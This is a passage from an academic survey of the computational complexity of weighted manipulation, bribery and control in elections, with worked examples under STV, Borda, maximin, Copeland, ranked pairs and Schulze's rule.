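Under STV, the coalition has to keep a rival from being eliminated first. Suppose 17 voters rank b, p, a, 12 rank a, b, p, and 12 rank p, a, b. The manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 6. If a is eliminated first, a's 12 votes pass to b, who wins with at least 29 of the 53 votes. So p can win only if b is eliminated first, which requires both a and p to have more than 17 first places. Each needs at least 6 more, and the coalition has exactly 12. If the coalition splits its weight evenly between them, b is eliminated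 with 17 votes, and p beats a by 35 to 18. With three candidates, plurality with runoff also eliminates only the candidate with the fewest first places, so the same proof applies.

For maximin, the proof uses three rivals whose weakest contests form a cycle:

- 20 voters rank a, b, c, p
- 20 rank b, c, a, p
- 11 rank c, a, b, p
- 15 rank p, c, a, b

The manipulators again have weights 2, 4 and 6. If they all rank p first, p has 27 supporters in every contest. Candidate c's weakest contest is against b, where c already has 26 supporters. A single manipulator who ranks c above b would lift c past p, so all of them must rank b above c. This leaves two possibilities for each ballot. If a is above b, then a is also above c and gains support in a's weakest contest. If b is above a, then b gains support in b's weakest contest. Both a and b start at 20 in these contests and can gain at most 6, because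 the weights are even and a gain of 8 would put either one ahead of p. The manipulators' weights total 12, so a and b must each gain exactly 6.

### When the whole coalition can vote alike

On the easy side of these thresholds, if the manipulators can succeed, they can do so by all casting the same ranking. The coalition can therefore act as a single voter with its members' combined weight, and it only has to test the m! possible ballots.

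For maximin with three candidates, suppose a plan succeeds with p first on every manipulator's ballot. There are two cases to consider:

1. Both a and b have fewer supporters against each other than against p. One of them, say a, has at least half the voters in the contest between them and therefore more than half against p. Then p's score is less than half and a's is at least half, so p cannot have won.
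2. One of them, say a, does at least as badly against p as against b. Then all the manipulators can rank p, a, b. Extra support for a against b doesn't raise a's score, because a's contest with p already determines it. It can only lower b's score.

The first case is impossible, so every successful plan has an equivalent in which nobody disagrees.

To be the sole winner under Copeland with three candidates, p must beat one rival and at least tie with the other. If p beats both, the order of the other two on the ballot does not matter. If p beats a and ties with b, p fails to win alone only if b beats a and so gets the same score as p. All the manipulators should therefore rank p first, a second and b third.

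In a regular cup, the coalition works upwards from the first round and finds every candidate who could win each part of the tournament. Candidate p can win a contest if p can reach it and can beat some candidate who could reach it from the other half. The manipulators rank everyone in p's half above everyone in the other half, and order the candidates within each half to produce the desired finalist. The order within one half doesn't affect contests in the other, so this works with any number of candidates and takes time on the order of m³ · n.

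Drawing the schedule after the vote removes this independence. Conitzer and colleagues show that the manipulators can still all vote alike with up to six candidates, but construct a seven-candidate election in which p has the best chance if a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. For manipulators with weights 2, 4 and 6, the other voters prefer b to a by 11, b to c by 1, and c to a by 1. The manipulators must all rank a above b to make a beat b. But a ballot with a above b can't also have b above c and c above a. At least half the manipulators' weight must support b against c, and at least half must support c against a, so each must get exactly half.

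### The value of a tie under Copeland

Copeland's threshold depends on the goal. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2008), in *Copeland Voting*, give a candidate 1 point for a win, 0 for a loss and α for a tie, where α is between 0 and 1. With three candidates, the complexity is:

| Goal | α = 0 | 0 < α < 1 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make p a co-winner | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
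| Make p the sole winner | NP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |

The usual version of Copeland has α = ½. With co-winners as the goal, it is therefore hard from three candidates, not four.

A small election shows how α < 1 differs from α = 1. One voter of weight 3 ranks a, b, p, and another of weight 3 ranks b, a, p. Manipulators with weights 1, 2 and 3 can make p tie with both rivals by all ranking p first, which gives p 2α points. If a and b also tie, all three candidates have 2α points and p is a co-winner. If one beats the other, the winner has 1 + α points, which is more than 2α when α < 1. In that case, the manipulators have to split their weight evenly between p, a, b and p, b, a. If α = 1, the winner between a and b has only 2 points, the same as p, so any split works.

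When p has to win outright and α = ½, manipulation becomes hard again with a fourth candidate. In Conitzer and colleagues' construction, p beats a and b, both of them beat c, and c beats p. If either a or b beats the other, the winner has the same score as p, so the manipulators again have to make a and b tie.

Copeland with α = 1 is also known as *Llull's rule*. *Complexity of Manipulative Actions When Voting with Ties* (2015) reports that weighted manipulation under this rule can be solved in polynomial time with four candidates too, for either goal. It also proves that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for any number of candidates if voters may have cyclic preferences, such as a over b, b over c and c over a. Each manipulator can then choose whom to support in each pairwise contest separately. The coalition never benefits from arranging a tie, since a tie gives both rivals a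 point, so it can vote as a bloc in each contest.

### Stopping a candidate from winning

Destructive manipulation is often much easier. In the Borda election for 1, 1, 4, the coalition cannot make p win, but it can defeat a. If all the manipulators rank p, b, a, a stays at 102 points while p gets 144 and b gets 174.

Conitzer and colleagues prove that this works for every rule that gives each candidate a *monotone* score, meaning one that never falls when a voter moves the candidate up. To defeat a candidate h, the coalition takes each rival in turn, ranks that rival first and h last on all its ballots, and checks whether h still wins. If any set of coalition ballots puts a rival ahead of h, the ballots tested for that rival do too, because they give the rival the highest possible score and h the lowest. The order of the other candidates doesn't affect this comparison, so m − 1 tests are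 enough, whatever the weights.

| Rules | Destructive manipulation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Borda, veto, Copeland, maximin | polynomial | monotone scores |
| Plurality, regular cup | polynomial | the coalition can try to elect each rival in turn |
| STV, plurality with runoff | NP-complete from 3 candidates | the coalition may have to keep two rivals in the count |

STV has no such score, because whether h wins depends on who is eliminated first. Suppose that 18 voters rank a, h, b, another 18 rank b, h, a, and 23 rank h, a, b. The manipulators have weights 2, 4 and 6, which brings the total to 71 votes. If h survives the first round, a or b is eliminated and at least 18 votes transfer to h. That gives h at least 41 votes, more than half.

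So the coalition can only defeat h in the first round, which requires both a and b to have more than 23 votes. Each needs 6 more, which uses all of the coalition's weight. With weights 2, 2 and 8, one of the two would gain at most 4 votes and be eliminated with at most 22. For integers that add up to 2K, the general construction has 6K, 6K and 8K − 1 sincere votes and doubles each integer to get the coalition's weights. The coalition therefore succeeds exactly when the integers can be divided into two groups with equal sums.

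### Ranked pairs and Schulze

Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule both depend on chains of head-to-head victories. Hemaspaandra and colleagues state that weighted manipulation of ranked pairs is NP-complete for every fixed number of candidates that is five or more, and solvable in polynomial time for four or fewer. For the polynomial cases, they argue that all the manipulators can vote alike.

However, the hardness proof in the 2014 revision of their paper contains a mistake. It uses four rivals, a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. According to the proof, an even split of the weights makes p win because the final ranking then has a₁ above b₁ and a₂ above b₂. But the construction also has two much larger margins, which put b₁ above a₂ and b₂ above a₁. No ranking can satisfy all four conditions, so ranked pairs discards one of the two smaller victories, and p loses even though the integers can be split evenly.

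In fact, the manipulators can all vote alike with any number of candidates. Suppose a plan succeeds, and let R be the final ranking that the rule produces, with p at the top. Now let every manipulator vote R:

1. Every margin that agrees with R stays the same or grows, and every margin that disagrees with R stays the same or shrinks.
2. Suppose a majority prefers y to x, but R has x above y. The rule overruled this majority because it had already fixed a chain of victories leading from x down to y.
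3. All the victories in that chain agree with R, so they are now at least as large as before, while the majority for y is no larger. The rule therefore still reaches the chain first.
4. The same reasoning applies to every pair, so the rule produces R again and p still wins.

Tie-breaking does not affect the argument, because margins that were unequal in the right direction stay that way, and equal margins either stay equal or become unequal in the right direction. The coalition can therefore test all m! rankings, so the problem is FPT in the number of candidates and cannot be NP-complete for any fixed number of them unless P = NP.

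*Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule* (Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2013) proves the corresponding result for Schulze's rule when the goal is to make a candidate c a co-winner. The proof converts any successful plan into one ranking that every manipulator can use instead. This ranking starts with c and follows the strongest paths from c to the other candidates, so those paths lose no strength. It also puts the candidates with the strongest paths back to c first, so no rival gains a stronger path back. In one of the paper's examples, manipulators with weights 10, 3 and 2 cast one ranking and a fourth with weight 5 casts another. All four can switch to a common third ranking, and c still wins.

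The result does not carry over directly to other goals. Under Schulze's rule, several candidates can tie as winners, so making a rival a co-winner may still leave a disliked candidate among the winners. Hemaspaandra and colleagues report that the manipulators sometimes have to cast different votes to make c the sole winner. In 2014, they listed the complexity of that version and of both destructive versions as open for coalitions with arbitrary weights.

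### Candidates on a line

In all these proofs, voters can rank the candidates in any order. Political scientists often assume instead that the candidates are on a line, for example from left to right, and that on each side of their favourite, voters like candidates less the further away they are. Such preferences are *single-peaked*. If three candidates are in the order a, p, b, nobody ranks p last, so only four of the six rankings are possible.

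In *The Shield that Never Was*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues (2009) studied elections in which all votes, including the manipulators', must be single-peaked and everyone knows the order of the candidates. They describe this model as widely studied but extreme, since even in a society focused on one issue, a few voters will care about something else.

With three candidates, the Borda problem becomes easy. If p is at one end of the line, every manipulator who ranks p first has to rank the middle candidate second, so the manipulators have no choice. If p is in the middle, every voter gives p at least 1 of the 3 points on a ballot. p's score is then at least average, so at most one rival can be ahead, and the manipulators rank that rival last. Veto also becomes easy, because no voter can veto the middle candidate.

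This argument depends on the scores. Under the rule (3, 1, 0), a voter who ranks p second gives p less than a third of the 4 points, so both rivals can be ahead of p. Suppose 15 voters rank a, p, b and another 15 rank b, p, a. Then a and b have 45 points each and p has 30. Manipulators with weights 1, 2 and 3 can raise p to 48 and give each rival 3 more points, so neither passes p. With weights 1, 1 and 4, one rival would reach at least 49. Weighted manipulation under this rule is therefore still NP-complete.

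Brandt, Brill and colleagues, in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections*, classify all scoring rules for single-peaked voters. For three candidates, their condition says that the problem is NP-complete exactly when

α₁ − α₂ > α₂ − α₃ > 0,

and polynomial otherwise. Borda fails the first inequality because both differences are 1. With four candidates, Borda is NP-complete again.

Under single-peaked preferences, adding candidates can make manipulation easier. Faliszewski and colleagues show this for *3-veto*, in which each voter gives no points to their last three candidates and one point to each of the others. Manipulation can be solved in polynomial time with up to four candidates, is NP-complete with five, and can be solved in polynomial time again with six or more.

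With five candidates in a line, each voter supports two adjacent candidates. If p is in the middle, the manipulators must support p together with either its left or right neighbour, and both neighbours may be close to winning. With six candidates, each voter supports three adjacent candidates. If p is third from the left, everyone who supports either candidate to its left also supports p, so those two cannot overtake p. The manipulators can safely support p and the two candidates to its left, without having to balance their votes between p's neighbours.

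Toby Walsh showed in 2007 that weighted manipulation under STV is NP-complete with three candidates even when all preferences are single-peaked. The proof for destructive manipulation needs only a small change to cover this case. Its sincere votes are already single-peaked along the order a, h, b, and the manipulators can vote a, h, b or b, h, a, because only their first choices matter in the round that eliminates h.

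## Weights in bribery and control, and the restrictions that remove the hardness

With two candidates, weighted manipulators simply all vote for p, but a briber still has to decide whom to pay. That decision is NP-complete if voters differ in both weight and price.

### Bribery with two candidates

Suppose three voters with weights 1, 2 and 3 all prefer c to p, and each charges a price equal to their weight. The briber has a budget of 3. The weights add up to 6, so p needs a weight of at least 3 to tie. The budget buys at most 3, so the briber has to buy exactly 3, either from the heaviest voter or from the other two. If the weights and prices are instead 1, 1 and 4, the briber can afford only the two light voters, and p loses by 4 to 2.

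In *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?*, Faliszewski and colleagues translate any Partition problem into such an election. For integers s₁, …, sₙ that add up to 2S, voter i has weight sᵢ and price sᵢ, and the budget is S. The bribery succeeds exactly when some of the integers add up to S. If p has to win outright, the proof still works after adding one voter of weight 1 and price 0 who already votes for p. The election uses plurality, but with two candidates every scoring rule that gives more points for first place than for second elects the same winner.

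The briber buys the heaviest voters first if only the weights differ, and the cheapest first if only the prices differ. When both differ, these orders can conflict, and the briber has to find the best combination of voters.

With more than two candidates, plurality bribery is still easy if voters have only weights or only prices, but buying the heaviest voters first may fail. Suppose a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5, and p has one of weight 2. Buying b's voter, the heaviest, brings p to 7 votes, but a still has 8. Buying one of a's voters brings p to 6 votes, ahead of b with 5 and a with 4.

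Faliszewski and colleagues solve this by guessing a limit r on the rivals' final scores:

1. For each rival with more than r votes, buy that rival's heaviest voters until the score is at most r.
2. If p has fewer than r votes, buy the heaviest remaining voters until p has r.
3. Compare the number of bribes with the number allowed.

In the example, r = 5 needs only one bribe, while r = 4 and r = 8 need two each. The briber only has to try values of r that equal a rival's score after the rival loses some number of their heaviest voters, because the highest-scoring rival after a successful bribery has such a score. With n voters, there are at most about n such values for each rival. The same method works for unweighted voters with prices if the briber buys the cheapest voters first and tries every r from 0 to n.

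The easy case depends on the briber being allowed to buy votes for p. A briber who wants to avoid suspicion might move votes only between p's rivals. Under this restriction, plurality bribery is NP-complete with three candidates even if all bribes are free. In the proof, p has one voter of weight S, a has voters whose weights add up to 2S, and b has none. To make p a co-winner, the briber has to move a weight of exactly S from a to b. If the voters have prices but equal weights, the restricted problem can be solved in polynomial time.

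### Bribery under other scoring rules

For a scoring rule (α₁, …, αₘ) with a fixed number of candidates, Faliszewski and colleagues settle every combination of weights and prices:

| Voters have | Polynomial | NP-complete |
|---|---|---|
| Prices only | every scoring rule | none |
| Weights only | α₂ = α₃ = … = αₘ | all others |
| Weights and prices | α₁ = αₘ | all others |

In the second row, as in weighted manipulation, the easy rules are plurality, its equivalents and the trivial rules. In the third row, only the trivial rules are easy.

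The result in the third row follows from two earlier proofs. For plurality, the two-candidate construction still works if one adds candidates whom nobody ranks first. For all other nontrivial rules, weighted manipulation is NP-complete, and manipulation is a special case of priced bribery.

The second row takes more work because, without prices, the briber can just as easily bribe voters who are not manipulators. Faliszewski and colleagues make these other voters so light that bribing one is never better than bribing a manipulator. Each manipulator weighs at least twice as much as any other voter and starts with a ballot that ranks p last. The briber can bribe as many voters as there are manipulators.

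In Borda with three candidates, bribing an ordinary voter of weight 3 gains p at most 12 points on a rival, which happens when the voter had ranked the rival first and p last and now swaps them. A manipulator of weight 6 can move p from last place to first and shift the other two down. This gives p 12 more points and the rivals none, so p gains at least 12 on each rival. The briber can therefore replace every ordinary voter on the list of bribes with a manipulator.

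This works only if the manipulators' weights do not differ too much. If one manipulator had a tiny weight, the ordinary voters would have to be even lighter, and the election might need enormously many of them. The proof therefore uses a version of Partition, still NP-complete, in which each of the n integers is at least 1/(n+2) of the total. The construction can then split each heavy ordinary voter into lighter ones with the same ranking, and the number of pieces grows only in proportion to n.

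### Weights and compact vote lists

Weights and compact vote lists both put large binary numbers into the input, but a number in a compact list stands for separate voters who can vote differently. In the previous section's Borda election for the integers 1, 1, 4, manipulators with weights 6, 6 and 24 could not make p win, because each rival had to be second on ballots with a total weight of 18. If the coalition instead consists of 36 voters of weight 1, p wins when 18 rank p, a, b and 18 rank p, b, a.

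Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra compare the two kinds of input for scoring rules with a fixed number of candidates:

| Attack | Weighted voters | Compact vote list |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | NP-complete unless α₂ = … = αₘ | polynomial for every scoring rule |
| Adding or deleting voters | NP-complete if the rule has three or more different scores | polynomial for every scoring rule |

The results in the last column use the integer programs with one unknown per ranking.

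Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra find that compact lists rarely make an easy problem hard, even when the number of candidates is unlimited. Greedy algorithms, network flows and matching algorithms can usually be adapted to work with counts. Dynamic programming does not work, because its tables have an entry for every possible total. For manipulation under some scoring rules, they replace it with a scheduling problem. Each rival is a machine, the points the manipulators have to give away are jobs, and each machine's deadline is the number of points that rival can receive without overtaking p. An integer program then finds a schedule if the rule gives points for a fixed number of places, such as (4, 3, 3, 2, 0, …, 0). This method does not cover Borda, where manipulation with many candidates is NP-complete even for ordinary lists.

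They found no natural problem that a compact list moves from polynomial to NP-hard, so they constructed an artificial one in which a candidate wins by receiving exactly half of all approvals. Suppose K voters approve only of p, and each candidate in a pool has their own supporters, who approve of nobody else. To make p win by adding candidates, an attacker has to choose candidates with exactly K supporters in total. With an ordinary list, the attacker can do this in polynomial time using a table of possible totals. With a compact list the problem is NP-complete, although an attacker with a small pool can still try every set. Weights have the same effect here, because adding candidates doesn't involve dividing votes.

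Kemeny's rule is a natural case in which compact lists make finding the winner more complex, though that problem is already NP-hard for ordinary lists with many candidates. Binary search can find the lowest Kemeny score by solving one NP-complete problem at each step. The number of steps is about the number of binary digits in the largest possible score, which is logarithmic in the input size for ordinary lists but can be polynomial for compact lists. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra prove that the winner problem for compact lists is complete for the class that allows polynomially many such steps.

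### Adding and deleting weighted voters

Weights cause less trouble when the attacker can only decide who takes part. Suppose that under approval voting, a leads p by 10 and b leads p by 7. The attacker can add voters from this pool:

| Approves of | Weights of the voters | Reduces the lead of |
|---|---|---|
| p and b | 6, 4, 3, 1 | a |
| p and a | 5, 3, 2 | b |
| p only | 4 | both |

Among voters with identical ballots, a heavier one is always at least as useful to p, so the attacker should add the heaviest first. Here it is enough to add three voters: the one of weight 6, the one of weight 5 and the one who approves only of p. Together they reduce a's lead by 10 and b's by 9. No two voters in the pool can close both gaps.

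In *Weighted Electoral Control*, Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra (2013) used this observation to solve the problem for k-approval by trying every possible number of additions for each type of ballot. This takes polynomial time for a fixed number of candidates, but the exponent grows with that number. Bredereck and colleagues improved the result to an FPT algorithm. Let g(x) be the total weight of the x heaviest voters who approve of p and b. Its values for x = 1 to 4 are 6, 10, 13 and 14. Each additional voter adds no more weight than the one before, so g is *concave*, whereas the cost functions for priced voters are convex. Similar linear inequalities describe g, but they limit the weight from above instead of the cost from below. The program therefore still needs only one whole-number unknown per type of ballot. For deletion, the attacker removes the heaviest voters of each type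 who do not approve of p.

Under Borda, adding a heavier voter can be worse for p than adding a lighter one with the same ranking. Suppose one voter of weight 1 ranks b, p, a, and the pool has two voters who rank a, p, b, one of weight 1 and one of weight 2. Adding the lighter voter gives every candidate 2 points. Adding the heavier one gives a 4 points, p 3 and b 2. Either voter helps p against b but hurts p against a, so the attacker needs to add enough weight for p to catch b, but not so much that a overtakes p.

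This becomes a proof of NP-completeness if the first voter has weight K and the voters in the pool have a total weight of 2K. If voters with total weight x are added, b gets 2K points, p gets K + x and a gets 2x. Candidate p ties or beats b only if x is at least K, and ties or beats a only if x is at most K. So p can win exactly when some of the weights in the pool add up to K. The 2013 paper extends this to every scoring rule with at least three different scores. The remaining rules are equivalent to k-approval or give all candidates the same score, so they are easy for a fixed number of candidates.

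Faliszewski and colleagues also state that, with three or more candidates, weighted voter control is NP-hard for every rule that elects the Condorcet winner as the sole winner whenever one exists. A small election shows why. A voter of weight 6 ranks b, p, a, and a voter of weight 1 ranks p, a, b. The pool has voters of weights 2, 4 and 6, who all rank a, p, b.

| Weight added | p against a | p against b | a against b | Condorcet winner |
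|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 to 4 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 6 | b |
| 6 | 7 to 6 | 7 to 6 | 7 to 6 | p |
| 8 | 7 to 8 | 9 to 6 | 9 to 6 | a |

If the attacker adds a weight of less than 6, b beats both other candidates, and if the attacker adds more than 6, a does. The attacker therefore has to add exactly 6, half the pool's weight. This is impossible if the pool's weights are 2, 2 and 8. Doubling the integers in any list turns it into such an election.

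Weighted control can thus be either easier or harder than weighted manipulation. With three candidates, the two compare as follows:

| Rule | Weighted manipulation | Adding weighted voters |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | polynomial | polynomial |
| Veto | NP-complete | polynomial |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Maximin | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Ranked pairs | polynomial | NP-complete |
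| Copeland, a tie worth as much as a win | polynomial | NP-complete |

Under veto, manipulators have to divide their weight between p's two rivals, whereas an attacker who adds voters can leave out anyone who vetoes p. Under maximin, ranked pairs and this version of Copeland, manipulators can all cast the same favourable ballot, but an attacker who adds voters has to choose from the ballots in the pool, and every one of them may help one of p's rivals.

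### Where the concave method stops

In weighted approval control, a voter of weight w reduces the lead of every rival they reject by w. This is a restricted form of *multiset multicover*, where the task is to choose at most a given number of sets that together meet every element's requirement, and each set can contribute a different amount to each element. Such a set is like a group of voters who arrive together, some of whom reject rival a while others reject rival b.

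Two sets that contribute to the same elements are then no longer easy to rank, because one may contribute more to the first element and the other more to the second. Bredereck and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete with only two elements. Their proof starts from the problem of choosing exactly half the integers on a list so that they add up to a target. Take the integers 2, 3, 5 and 6 and the target 8. Each integer k becomes a set that contributes k to the first element and 20 − k to the second:

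| Integer | Contribution to the first element | Contribution to the second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 14 |

The requirements are 8 for the first element and 32 for the second, and the solution may use at most two sets. One set is not enough for the second element, so the solution needs two. Their integers must add up to at least 8 to meet the first requirement and at most 8 to meet the second, so the sum must be exactly 8. The sets for 2 and 6 work, as do those for 3 and 5. If the target were 10, the requirements would be 10 and 30, and no pair would meet both.

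If each set also has a price, the problem is NP-complete even with a single element. The reduction turns each integer k into a set that contributes k to the requirement and has price k. The requirement and the budget are each half the sum of the integers. With two candidates, this is the problem of adding voters who differ in both weight and price.

Bredereck and colleagues give an FPT algorithm for an approximate version without prices. If an exact solution exists, then for any ε > 0 the algorithm finds a permitted number of sets whose total shortfall is less than ε times the sum of all the requirements.

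### Small weights

All these proofs need large weights, many different weights and many voters for the attacker to choose from. An attacker can check whether the input has all three features, and if it lacks one, the problem may be easy.

If the weights add up to a small number, *dynamic programming* is fast enough. It works like the table for Partition, but each entry also records a price. Suppose four voters support c and nobody supports p:

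| Voter | Weight | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The total weight is 12, so p needs 6. The next table gives the lowest price for each amount of weight, using only the voters considered so far. A dash means no combination has that weight.

| Voters considered | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
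| 1 | 0 | – | – | – | – | 6 | – |
| 1 and 2 | 0 | – | – | 4 | – | 6 | 10 |
| 1 to 3 | 0 | – | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| 1 to 4 | 0 | 3 | – | 4 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

Each entry in a row is the lower of the price in the row above and the price of reaching the same weight by buying the new voter. For example, voter 3 has weight 3 and price 4, so adding voter 3 to the entry of 4 for weight 3 gives a price of 8 for weight 6. The cheapest successful bribery therefore costs 8 and buys voters 2 and 3. Buying the heaviest voters first would cost 10, and buying the cheapest first would cost 11.

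The table has about as many entries as the number of voters times the weight that p needs, so the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the weights are in unary. Small prices help just as much under plurality, because the table can instead record the greatest weight that each amount of money buys.

With more than two candidates under plurality, bringing every rival down to a limit as cheaply as possible and then buying whatever votes p still lacks can cost more than necessary. Suppose c has two voters, one with weight and price 10 and the other with weight and price 7. The cheapest way to bring c down to 10 votes is to buy the second voter, but p then has only 7 votes and needs the first voter too, for a total of 17. Buying only the first voter costs 10 and makes p win. Faliszewski and colleagues avoid this problem by trying each rival who might finish highest and, if the prices are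 small, each amount the briber might spend on that rival's voters. The rival's remaining score becomes the limit for all the others, and they use further tables to find the most weight the rest of the budget can buy within that limit.

Small weights also make priced bribery polynomial for every other scoring rule with a fixed number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues track the total weight of each ranking, but tracking p's lead over each rival is enough. Under Borda with three candidates and a total weight of 100, each of the two leads is between −200 and 200, so each stage of the table has at most 401² = 160,801 entries. Each additional candidate adds a lead to track, so this method gives an XP algorithm rather than an FPT one. The same table works for adding voters if it records the number of voters added instead of the price.

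Weighted bribery is NP-complete under these other rules even when every voter charges 1, unless the rule is equivalent to plurality or trivial.

### Few distinct weights

Bribery can remain tractable with large weights if only a few different weights occur. Voters with the same ranking, weight and price are interchangeable, so an integer program can count them together. With three candidates, four different weights and five different prices, the bribery program needs 36 · 4 · 5 = 720 unknowns. A weight of a million appears only as a coefficient, which Lenstra's algorithm can handle. Hemaspaandra and colleagues use this grouping to prove that weighted and priced bribery under Schulze's rule and ranked pairs is FPT in the combined number of candidates, distinct weights and distinct prices. The grouping also works for scoring rules because the points are still linear in the unknowns.

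For scoring rules, limiting the number of distinct weights is enough, and the number of distinct prices can be unlimited. Within each group of voters who share a ranking and a weight, the briber can buy the cheapest first. The group's cost is then a convex function of the number of voters bought, which the integer program can handle.

For manipulation, only the manipulators' weights matter. The other votes are fixed, so the program can add them up in advance, however many different weights they have. If each of the 200 members of the previous section's coalition has weight 1, 5 or 20, the program needs 18 unknowns instead of 1,200.

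### Few manipulators or few bribes

A coalition of k members has at most k different weights, so manipulation is also easy when k and the number of candidates m are both small. The coalition can try all (m!)^k combinations of ballots without using an integer program. Under Borda with three candidates, every manipulator can rank p first, which leaves two possible ballots each. Twenty manipulators then have about a million combinations to try, whatever their weights.

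If a briber may change at most k votes, Faliszewski and colleagues suggest trying every set of k voters as the manipulators. With 100 voters and three bribes, there are 161,700 sets. With three candidates, each set has 6³ = 216 combinations of new ballots, or about 35 million plans in total. The search takes polynomial time for any fixed k, but the exponent grows with k. With ten bribes, there are more than 10^13 sets of voters.

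## Uncertain votes and voters who move in groups

Enumeration is fast when voters have equal weight and there are few candidates, because the attacker knows everyone else's vote and can treat voters with the same ranking as interchangeable. If either condition fails, a problem can be hard with two or three candidates, even when every voter has weight one or when nobody is trying to manipulate the election.

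### The chance that a candidate wins

Suppose a, b and p compete under approval voting. Seven voters will certainly approve only p. Three more voters have weights 2, 4 and 6, and each flips a fair coin to decide whether to approve only a or only b. There are eight equally likely outcomes:

| Weights that go to a | Votes for a | Votes for b | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 12 | b |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | b |
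| 4 | 4 | 8 | b |
| 2 and 4 | 6 | 6 | p |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | p |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 4 | a |
| 4 and 6 | 10 | 2 | a |
| all | 12 | 0 | a |

Candidate p wins outright with probability 1/4. If the weights are 2, 2 and 8, no outcome gives a and b six votes each, so the probability is 0.

Conitzer and colleagues turn any Partition problem into such an election. For integers that add up to 2K, p gets 2K + 1 certain votes, and each integer gets an undecided voter whose weight is twice that integer. Then p has a chance of winning exactly when the integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Even deciding whether p's chance is greater than zero is therefore NP-hard with three candidates. Manipulation under approval voting is trivial by comparison, with or without weights, because every manipulator approves only p. This problem is hard because the undecided voters are not trying to help p, and their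 votes may or may not balance.

For other rules, hardness follows from the hardness of weighted manipulation. If a weighted coalition wants p to win, we can replace each manipulator with a voter of the same weight who is equally likely to cast any ranking. Then p's chance of winning is above zero exactly when the coalition could have succeeded. In the Borda election with manipulators of weights 6, 12 and 18, 2 of the 6³ = 216 combinations of ballots make p win, so p's chance is 1/108. With weights 6, 6 and 24, it is zero. Calculating p's chance is therefore NP-hard with three candidates under Borda, veto, STV and plurality with runoff, and with four under maximin and Copeland, even if the voters decide independently.

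The next problem adds a single manipulator, who wants to know whether they can cast a vote that gives p more than a given probability r of winning. If the manipulator has weight 0, their vote changes nothing, and the question is again how likely p is to win. So this problem is NP-hard too.

A manipulator may be able to choose the best vote without knowing the probability. Under approval voting, for example, approving only p always gives p the best chance. Conitzer and colleagues answer this objection by sketching a case where the manipulator needs the probability. Suppose the manipulator values a victory for p at 1, a victory for a at r, and any other result at 0. One vote guarantees that a wins, and another gives p a chance but ensures that a loses. The second vote is better only if p's chance exceeds r. This can happen under STV if a sincere vote for b keeps b in the count and so ensures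 that a wins.

The proofs concern the difference between p having no chance of winning and having a chance that may be tiny. With 200 undecided voters, there are about 10^60 equally likely outcomes, and p might win in only two of them. Few voters would give up a safe result for such a small chance. A voter who needs only a rough estimate can simulate 10,000 elections and count p's victories, which usually gives the probability to within one percentage point.

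### Replacing weights with identical votes

So far the undecided voters have had different weights. Conitzer and colleagues remove the weights by replacing each voter of weight k with k voters of weight one who always vote alike. In the approval example, the undecided voters would form groups of 2, 4 and 6, with one coin flip deciding how each group votes.

This step assumes that the input describes each group once and gives its size in binary. Conitzer and colleagues state that their proofs fail if the sizes are in unary or if each voter is described separately. As in the hardness proof for Borda, the integers may be too large to represent by listing that many voters one by one.

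If the input lists every voter and the groups decide independently, the problem becomes easy for any fixed number of candidates. An algorithm can add one group at a time and keep a table of the probability of each combination of vote totals. In the approval example, the table needs only 13 entries, one for each number of votes that candidate a might receive.

The correlation between voters also affects p's chance of winning. If the 12 undecided voters each flip their own coin, p wins when exactly six choose a, which has probability 924/4,096, or about 23%. Grouping then has no effect, so the probability is the same for sizes 2, 4 and 6 as for 2, 2 and 8.

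A single manipulator among equal voters must have weight one, not zero, and that one vote can create a tie. With groups of 2, 2 and 8, a manipulator who approves p raises p's total from 7 to 8, and p ties with a if a receives exactly 8 votes. Doubling every number except the manipulator's weight prevents the tie. Then p has 14 certain votes plus the manipulator's, for a total of 15, while a rival who had 8 votes now has 16.

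This scaling works whenever the original election cannot end in a tie that one small vote would break. Conitzer and colleagues use it to prove that the single manipulator's problem is NP-hard for the same rules and numbers of candidates as before, except for Copeland. For Copeland with four candidates, where such ties can occur, they instead replace an undecided voter of weight one with the manipulator. The proof still works because Partition remains NP-complete when one of the integers is 1.

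### Knowing when to stop collecting votes

Uncertainty also matters to an organizer who collects votes gradually and wants to stop as soon as the winner is certain. *Complexity of Terminating Preference Elicitation* (Walsh, 2008) studies the problem of deciding when to stop. If all votes count equally and the number of candidates is fixed, enumerating the ways to complete the votes takes polynomial time. With weighted votes under STV, the problem is *coNP-complete* with three or more candidates. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for problems in which a "no" is easy to check, here by giving two ways to complete the votes that elect different candidates.

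Suppose 17 votes ranking b, p, a, 12 ranking a, b, p and 12 ranking p, b, a have arrived, and three voters with weights 2, 4 and 6 have yet to reply. As in the similar STV election for weighted manipulation, b is eliminated first only if a and p each get exactly six of the missing votes, and otherwise b wins. An even split is possible here (6 against 2 + 4), so the organizer has to wait. With weights 2, 2 and 8, no even split is possible, so b has already won.

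All these votes are single-peaked along the order a, b, p, and the missing votes can be too, so knowing that preferences are single-peaked doesn't make the problem easier. But under plurality, Borda and veto, the organizer can decide in polynomial time for any number of candidates, even with weights. The test is the same as for destructive manipulation, with the missing voters as the coalition and the leader as the target.

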